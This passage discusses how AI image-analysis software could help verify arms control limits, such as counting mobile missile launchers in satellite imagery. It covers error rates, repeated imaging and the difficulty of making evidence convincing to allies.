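A Secure World Foundation report on a 2022 event divides verification into monitoring, analysing, evaluating, resolving and acting. AI helps most with monitoring and analysing. Gleason expects it to learn what normal behaviour looks like and direct analysts to anything unusual. A clear rule makes this easier, because checking a 700 km limit takes only a measurement and some arithmetic, while software that looks for suspicious approaches has to judge what is unusual.

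Image-reading software could also monitor nuclear limits now that American and Russian inspectors no longer visit each other's bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* suggests putting unique markings on mobile launchers and bombers so that satellites can count them. A country could also uncover the warheads on a missile as a satellite passed overhead. The pictures would show the maximum number of warheads the missile might carry, but not whether each object was a warhead or a decoy.

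Software will make mistakes, but they matter less in verification than in missile warning because there is more time to correct them. Suppose a program checks 200,000 images a year for hidden launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, or 200 images. If each takes an hour to examine, one analyst could review them all in five weeks.

Taking repeated pictures also reduces the chance of missing a launcher. If the program recognises a hidden launcher in 60 per cent of images and each miss is independent, the chance that it misses the launcher in all ten images is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. If a camouflage net causes the program to miss the launcher every time, more pictures don't help.

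A government that accuses another of cheating also has to persuade its allies, and perhaps the accused. A score of 87 per cent from a secret program will convince few of them, so the government would need to release the pictures and let others examine them. But the same pictures can help an enemy find the launchers, so China might accept such checks only if its launchers were in their garrisons on agreed dates and free to scatter afterwards.
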